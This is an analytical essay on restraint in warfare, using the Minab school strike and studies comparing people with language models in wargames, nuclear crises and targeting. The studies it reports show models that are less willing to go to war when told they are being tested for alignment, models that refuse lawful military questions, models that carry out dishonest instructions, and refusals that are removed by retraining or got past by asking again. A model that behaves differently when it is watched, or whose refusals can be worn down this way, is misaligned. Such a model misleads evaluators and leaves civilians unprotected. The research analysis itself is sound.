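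Checking the target again would have been easy. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had a website and had been online for years. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, and a current satellite photograph would have shown the walls and the separate entrance.

The commanders also had more time than anyone in the air-defence cases. A building in Minab could not attack anyone, and 25 senators noted in a letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war (U.S. Senate, 2026). The commanders could have left the sites with old intelligence for the second day, even if surprise was a reason to hit as many targets as possible at the start.

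It is unclear whether Central Command used the optional vetting procedure. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If it was skipped, the lawyers could not have made up for that, since they would have seen a lawful naval facility in the DIA's entry. It is also unknown whether anyone reconsidered after the first missile. Unlike the helicopter crews at Uruzgan, people launching cruise missiles from a ship may have no picture of what they are hitting, and all three missiles may have been on their way before the first one landed.

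Very little of this concerns a reluctance to kill. The people who approved the strike were working from an entry for a naval building, and nothing in it would have made them think of a classroom. In 2018 Human Rights Watch had looked to an innate resistance to killing for protection. Its demands in this case fit the evidence more closely: better verification of targets, public findings and discipline for those responsible.

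### People's mistakes at the software's pace

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti within three weeks that humans had made the mistake, which many critics had at first blamed on AI. Analysts had missed subtle changes in the images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The compound was probably on a list that Central Command had built over decades, and the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it has already identified. Officials involved in the inquiry also considered an AI error unlikely, according to Just Security. The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

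Software might even have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have been enough to prevent it, and a program can do both for every site on a list. The military already had tools for comparing images, but in common practice they were used only when a human reviewer noticed something odd and requested them. A reviewer who had only the old picture had no reason to do so. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted software to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

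On this evidence, Maven probably did not choose the school. If so, Minab is a case of people approving a bad entry made by other people, and it can't show how often officers catch software's mistakes. Accounts differ on Maven's role in the rest of the campaign. The Decoder states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas the New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

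Critics of Maven argue that the volume of targets leaves reviewers too little time to check them. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Hundreds of locations had been listed as potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, though it is not known whether the school was one of them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers' windows for checking intelligence were "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in Washington made the same complaint.

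A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the strikes, not the time available for review. Staff had worked on some of the sites for years. If an analyst took one hour to compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one working week. The military had weeks to prepare, so checking the sites was a question of staffing and priorities.

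The American military was short of targeting specialists. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Wall Street Journal found that the mechanisms for human review lacked funding, according to The Decoder. Maven made planning a strike much faster, but at least as the military was using it, it did not speed up checking whether a database entry from the previous decade was still true.

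Volume may also have mattered because slower planning would have limited commanders to a fraction of the list on the first day, and they would have had to choose the most valuable sites. An outlying building at a provincial naval base might not have been among them. This is speculation, and Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so the base could have been on a shorter list too. But limited planning capacity restrains an army regardless of anyone's conscience. An army that can plan only 100 strikes a day leaves the mistaken entries beyond those 100 unbombed, and the software removes that protection unless checking speeds up as much as planning does.

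American officials said people still approved every target, according to Newser. If so, at least one person, and probably several, approved the target in the Minab strike. Directive 3000.09 would hardly have helped, because it governs autonomous weapons. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies the existing process can speed up that kind of error. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

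### The unpublished investigation

Cohen's sources said the military had not done all of that checking either. Within a week of the strike, it completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available intelligence. An American official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. The officer who led that investigation came from outside Central Command and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the details. As a result, the sources said, commanders who were still bombing Iran could not learn from the mistake.

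The investigator submitted a report in April. The official told CNN that it had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The 25 senators asked for the complete report by 20 July, and Trump said that month that he didn't think "there can be a conclusive report". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased.

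The report might show who saw the warnings and whether anyone proposed taking the school off the list. It would be less useful for calculating a veto rate unless it also covered the other targets. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war and presumably rejected some, but the published accounts don't give the number. We therefore can't tell from Minab, or from Uruzgan, how often reviewers miss such a mistake.

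## Whether automated systems show less restraint than people

The people who approved the Minab strike showed too little restraint, but that counts against human operators only if a machine in their place would have shown more. Most of the evidence so far covers only the people.

Automated systems differ too much for one comparison to cover them all. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. A weapon that follows fixed rules attacks when its sensors detect what its designers specified. It cannot refuse an order, so any restraint must be in the rules. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can decline requests. Armed forces mainly want language models for planning and advice. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists American contracts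 for such work, including Thunderforge, a project to draft operations plans and compare courses of action. A model used this way does not fire weapons, but the options it recommends or refuses to write may affect how much force a commander uses.

### The argument for calmer machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a machine could wait where a frightened soldier would shoot, and he also expected machines to behave better because they feel no anger. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes him as writing that robots can be "designed without emotions that cloud their judgment". His evidence about soldiers included a US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to hitting a civilian or damaging property when it wasn't necessary, and troops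 with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

The survey is good evidence that anger makes soldiers treat civilians worse, although it relied on what soldiers would admit and did not count unlawful killings. It can't show how a robot would behave. A machine without anger can still misidentify a friendly jet as a missile, as the Patriot computers did.

Arkin's point about fear is strongest for a robot that takes a soldier's place at close quarters, for example when searching a house. The robot can hold fire until the other side shoots, and if waiting proves to be a mistake, the army loses only equipment. That advantage shrinks when the machine is protecting people, as an air-defence battery does, because waiting then puts their lives at risk.

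The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that campaigners against autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well and keeps anger out of his decisions. Heller challenges this picture with decades of psychological research on bias, stress and the body's limits. He predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

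Heller gives three replies to the argument that machines lack compassion: soldiers can obey the laws of war without feeling compassion, stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good, and compassion itself sometimes leads to bad outcomes. The first reply does not answer Shany and Shereshevsky, who value mercy towards people the law would let a soldier kill. The second matters most for counting deaths, but nobody has measured the harm or the good. The revenge killings at Niezdów and My Lai support it, while Thompson's rescue of the villagers counts against it.

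Heller also denies that an autonomous weapon decides anything. It carries out targeting rules, so the people who set the rules have decided whom it will kill. If that is right, replacing a soldier with a machine replaces one person's judgement with the earlier judgement of other people. They are out of danger and can consult lawyers and test their rules. But they can't see the person who will die, and an engineer is unlikely to anticipate Orwell's half-dressed soldier. The rule-writers may also make mistakes that a weapon then repeats even though it cannot panic, as happened with the Patriot computers' criteria.

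### Killing without anger

In their reply to Arkin and Heller, Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers are often confused, distressed and volatile, and that rage, fear and hatred have driven them to murder innocent people. But they think this picture leaves out the historical killing that was done calmly, much of which was worse. Colonial armies and genocidal states sorted people into categories, spread the responsibility widely and made killing routine. In the Second Boer War, British columns swept the country as if on a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured or wounded.

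According to Renic and Schwarz, when killers treat a person only as a member of a category, they stop looking for differences that might show he is innocent. The killers also come to rely on authority and routine, and feel less responsible for what they do. Autonomous weapons would intensify both effects, because they select people by their data and leave the supervisor little to do.

Most of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 felt disgust rather than rage at Józefów and still killed, so taking anger out of war would not remove every cause of atrocity.

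Still, the leaders in these historical cases had already decided to kill or uproot a population, and the system carried out their decision. An army could be just as systematic about enforcing narrow targeting rules. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the laws of war are themselves standardised, and they aim their criticism at systems that put classifying and eliminating targets first. Whether an autonomous weapon belongs to that group depends on the army that uses it. Their more general reply to Heller's point about rules is that engineers train modern systems on data instead of writing out every rule, so nobody may know exactly what a weapon will treat as a target. Engineers also improve such systems by learning from errors, and in war those errors can kill people.

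### People and models in the same game

Researchers can give people and language models the same decisions, which is hard to do with weapons. In the best-known early comparison, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 national-security specialists in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommends when the Americans may fire and how they may use a new AI weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of what the team recommended. It misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team must plan a response.

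The researchers gave the same game to three OpenAI models, all now long out of date: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion for a team of six imaginary players. Each model played 80 games in the final comparison. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the specialists did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

All three models recommended "hold fire unless fired upon", the choice closest to restraint, more often than the specialists did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically, which could escalate the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether teams that began with de-escalation later chose aggressive actions after the misfire.

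| Team | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

People who started cautiously stayed cautious somewhat more often than the models did, but the gap between the specialists and GPT-4 is well within the margin of error.

Longer simulated discussions also led the models to make more aggressive choices and made them less likely to recommend holding fire at all costs. Telling the models that every player was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. The imaginary players seldom disagreed, even when instructed to, so the simulations largely lacked the objections that someone on a real team might raise.

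The comparison has another weakness as a test of restraint, because the researchers told the models to imitate a team of people accurately. A model that played aggressively may have been predicting what American officials would do, and it might answer differently if an officer asked for its own recommendation.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four crisis exercises, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models were given the same briefings and lists of options that groups of students had received. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise did not have, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched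 the students' 17% to 33% of the time.

The severity of the actions the models chose is more relevant to restraint than how often they disagreed with the students, since two classes of students might disagree with each other almost as often. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round. Severity increased most for Gemini and Claude, while the students' increase was in the middle of the range. Solopova and colleagues therefore found that some models escalated more than people and others less, in exercises where few choices involved killing anyone.

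### Models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

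In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The 95% figure seems to include any action at or above tactical use on the scale, and threats of an all-out strike rank above it. Some of the 20 games may therefore have involved threats but no nuclear explosion, though the figure is often quoted as the rate at which AI uses nuclear weapons.

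The models never chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When they backed down, they only reduced the violence. Payne also found that time limits greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game (all-out war = 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
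| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended war games against other models because its opponents learned that it would not respond forcefully. In games with a deadline, holding back meant certain defeat, and GPT-5.2 escalated, but it tried to limit its attacks to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached all-out war twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

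No people played Payne's game, so its results can't show that models are less restrained than leaders or officers. The rules also gave players little reason to accept defeat, because none of them would have to live in the country after the war. People can also be willing to launch in a simulation, and by one account about two-thirds of Weiner's participants were. The two games are too different to rank people against models, but Payne's results are evidence against assuming that a model that is cautious in one situation will be cautious in another.

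A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

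GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so the choice of models alone cannot explain the difference between them. Payne's models played against an opponent over many turns and could lose, while Jensen's gave one piece of advice per question. A staff officer asking once for options is closer to Jensen's study, and a system that manages a whole campaign would be closer to Payne's.

Jensen and colleagues found that the models they tested recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, so the country being advised mattered more. Some differences between countries may be reasonable, because governments have different nuclear doctrines. The researchers did not ask human experts the same questions,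 so they can't say whether experts would have recommended nuclear threats or use more or less often.

### One sentence about testing

Newer models also change their answers when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high or low chances of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and cost. In half the trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

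Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with declines in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. A model that is told it is taking a safety test could therefore seem much more restrained than it would be in use. People also behave better when observed, but an army could not rely on a test that officers passed only when they knew they were being tested.

The added sentence also changed which factors most influenced the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. Chupilkin found that this happened mostly because success and public support mattered less. After he adjusted for the lower scores, the weight on civilian deaths had not clearly changed. The models had become more reluctant to start any war, but not clearly better at distinguishing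 wars that would kill many civilians from those that would not.

### Choosing targets

Drinkall tested choices closer to an operator's work in 90 simulated conflicts, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for countries and selected military actions over several turns. All three attacked some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian casualties as the fighting continued, from an average value of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

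*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models would act in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The best commercial models mostly stayed within the laws of war, but small models that could run on equipment in the field broke them in nearly 70% of cases. The small models may therefore be the least fit to choose targets, even though they are the most suitable for a weapon that has lost contact with headquarters. Models committed fewer violations when they set out their reasoning first, but this takes time and computing power, which are scarce in the field.

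Neither experiment had officers work through the same scenarios, so neither compares the models directly with people. A rate of illegal recommendations near 70% would be disastrous in any army, so Li's small models are probably worse than trained officers. The results for the better models don't support such a confident judgement. The experiments measure knowledge of the law and understanding of the scene as well as restraint. A model may attack a protected building because it missed a detail, as the people at Minab did.

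### Obeying bad instructions

When a commander gives an unlawful order, the outcome depends on whether the recipient carries it out. Nils Köbis and colleagues compared people with language models in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Participants wrote instructions for either another person or a language model to report results on their behalf, and could earn money from dishonest reports. One task, for example, paid more for higher die rolls. The language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions on cheating reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

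The experiment supports the idea that people sometimes refuse instructions that machines follow, but it involved only small sums of money. No experimenter or superior was urging the people to comply, and Milgram's participants were much more obedient when an experimenter urged them on. Developers have also trained models specifically to refuse violent requests, and they may not have trained them to refuse to cheat at dice.

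Models usually refuse to help with obvious war crimes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a test in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war, such as targeting civilians or using banned weapons. Most refused more than 90% of them, and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused more than 98%. These prompts made the crime obvious, but a real planner might ask for a list of buildings near a road junction without mentioning that one is a school, which would give the model no reason to refuse.

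Models also refuse many requests that break no law. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 34 models. The veterans considered every question legitimate and common in military work, but they chose ones that a model was likely to flag as unsafe. One Amazon model refused 98.2% of them and GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, while DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%.

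EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the study, sells military models and benefits if customers think ordinary models refuse too much. The study's questions also draw refusals more often than a soldier's requests would in a normal day. Even so, the results show that a high refusal rate is as weak a measure of a model's restraint as a high veto rate is of an officer's. Refusing lawful requests can also do harm, since a soldier who asks about a terrorist tactic may be trying to defend against it.

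GPT-5.2 refused nearly all the veterans' questions, yet reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every Payne deadline game. It may have treated the games as fiction, which would be reasonable. But the contrast suggests that the form of a request can matter more than the violence it involves, and a commander who wanted help with an unlawful attack could present it as an exercise.

### Whether a trained refusal is restraint

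A model that refuses to plan an attack it could have planned is holding back from force in the ordinary sense, and the people it spares are just as safe even though it feels nothing. The refusal is still restraint even if it came from training, since people may also learn their reluctance to use force, as Marshall and Cushman both suggested.

Like models, people seem sensitive to wording, since those in the nuclear and shock experiments also appeared more willing to refuse when researchers made refusal an explicit option. The larger differences between models and people are in how refusal varies and who can remove it.

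Copies of a model have the same training and share the same tendencies, but each answer is partly a matter of chance. In Jensen's results, all five runs of the same question produced the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These results complicate the assumption behind the example of a coup carried out by copies of one AI, which was that all the copies would refuse the same order.

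A person who has refused an order will usually remember it and refuse again, but a model in a new conversation typically has no record of its last answer. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore keep asking. If each attempt is independent, even a small chance of compliance makes it likely that the model will comply after enough attempts.

| Chance of refusal each time | Complies at least once in 10 attempts | Complies at least once in 100 attempts |
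|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may refuse one request every time and grant another every time, and repeating the request then changes nothing. The table is also less worrying if the system records refusals and a person reviews them. Without such a record, a refusal rate of 99% gives much less protection than it appears to, because a planner can ask the model again, whereas the officers at Józefów had to find another man when one stepped aside.

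Whoever controls a model can also change it. FitzGerald and colleagues altered one of their company's models so that it answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions instead of 3%, and its performance on other military tasks fell by only 2% on average. When they removed almost all refusals, so that the model answered 93% of the questions, performance fell by about 14%. They recommend that armies train models from the start without the refusals that hinder soldiers, while keeping other safety behaviour. An army that followed this advice would still need a way to preserve refusals of unlawful orders, and FitzGerald and colleagues did not test whether their altered model kept them.

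Armies reduce human refusal too, by drilling soldiers, choosing willing ones and moving objectors into other jobs. But this takes time and never works on everyone, as Józefów showed. No one could have identified beforehand the men who would refuse there and changed them so they would obey, so a commander who needs many people has to worry that some will refuse.

If a commander is trying to avoid killing civilians, he has no reason to remove a model's refusals, and the danger is that all copies of the model overlook the same mistake. If he wants the civilians dead, a refusal protects them only if someone else controls the model's training or can stop him from replacing the model.
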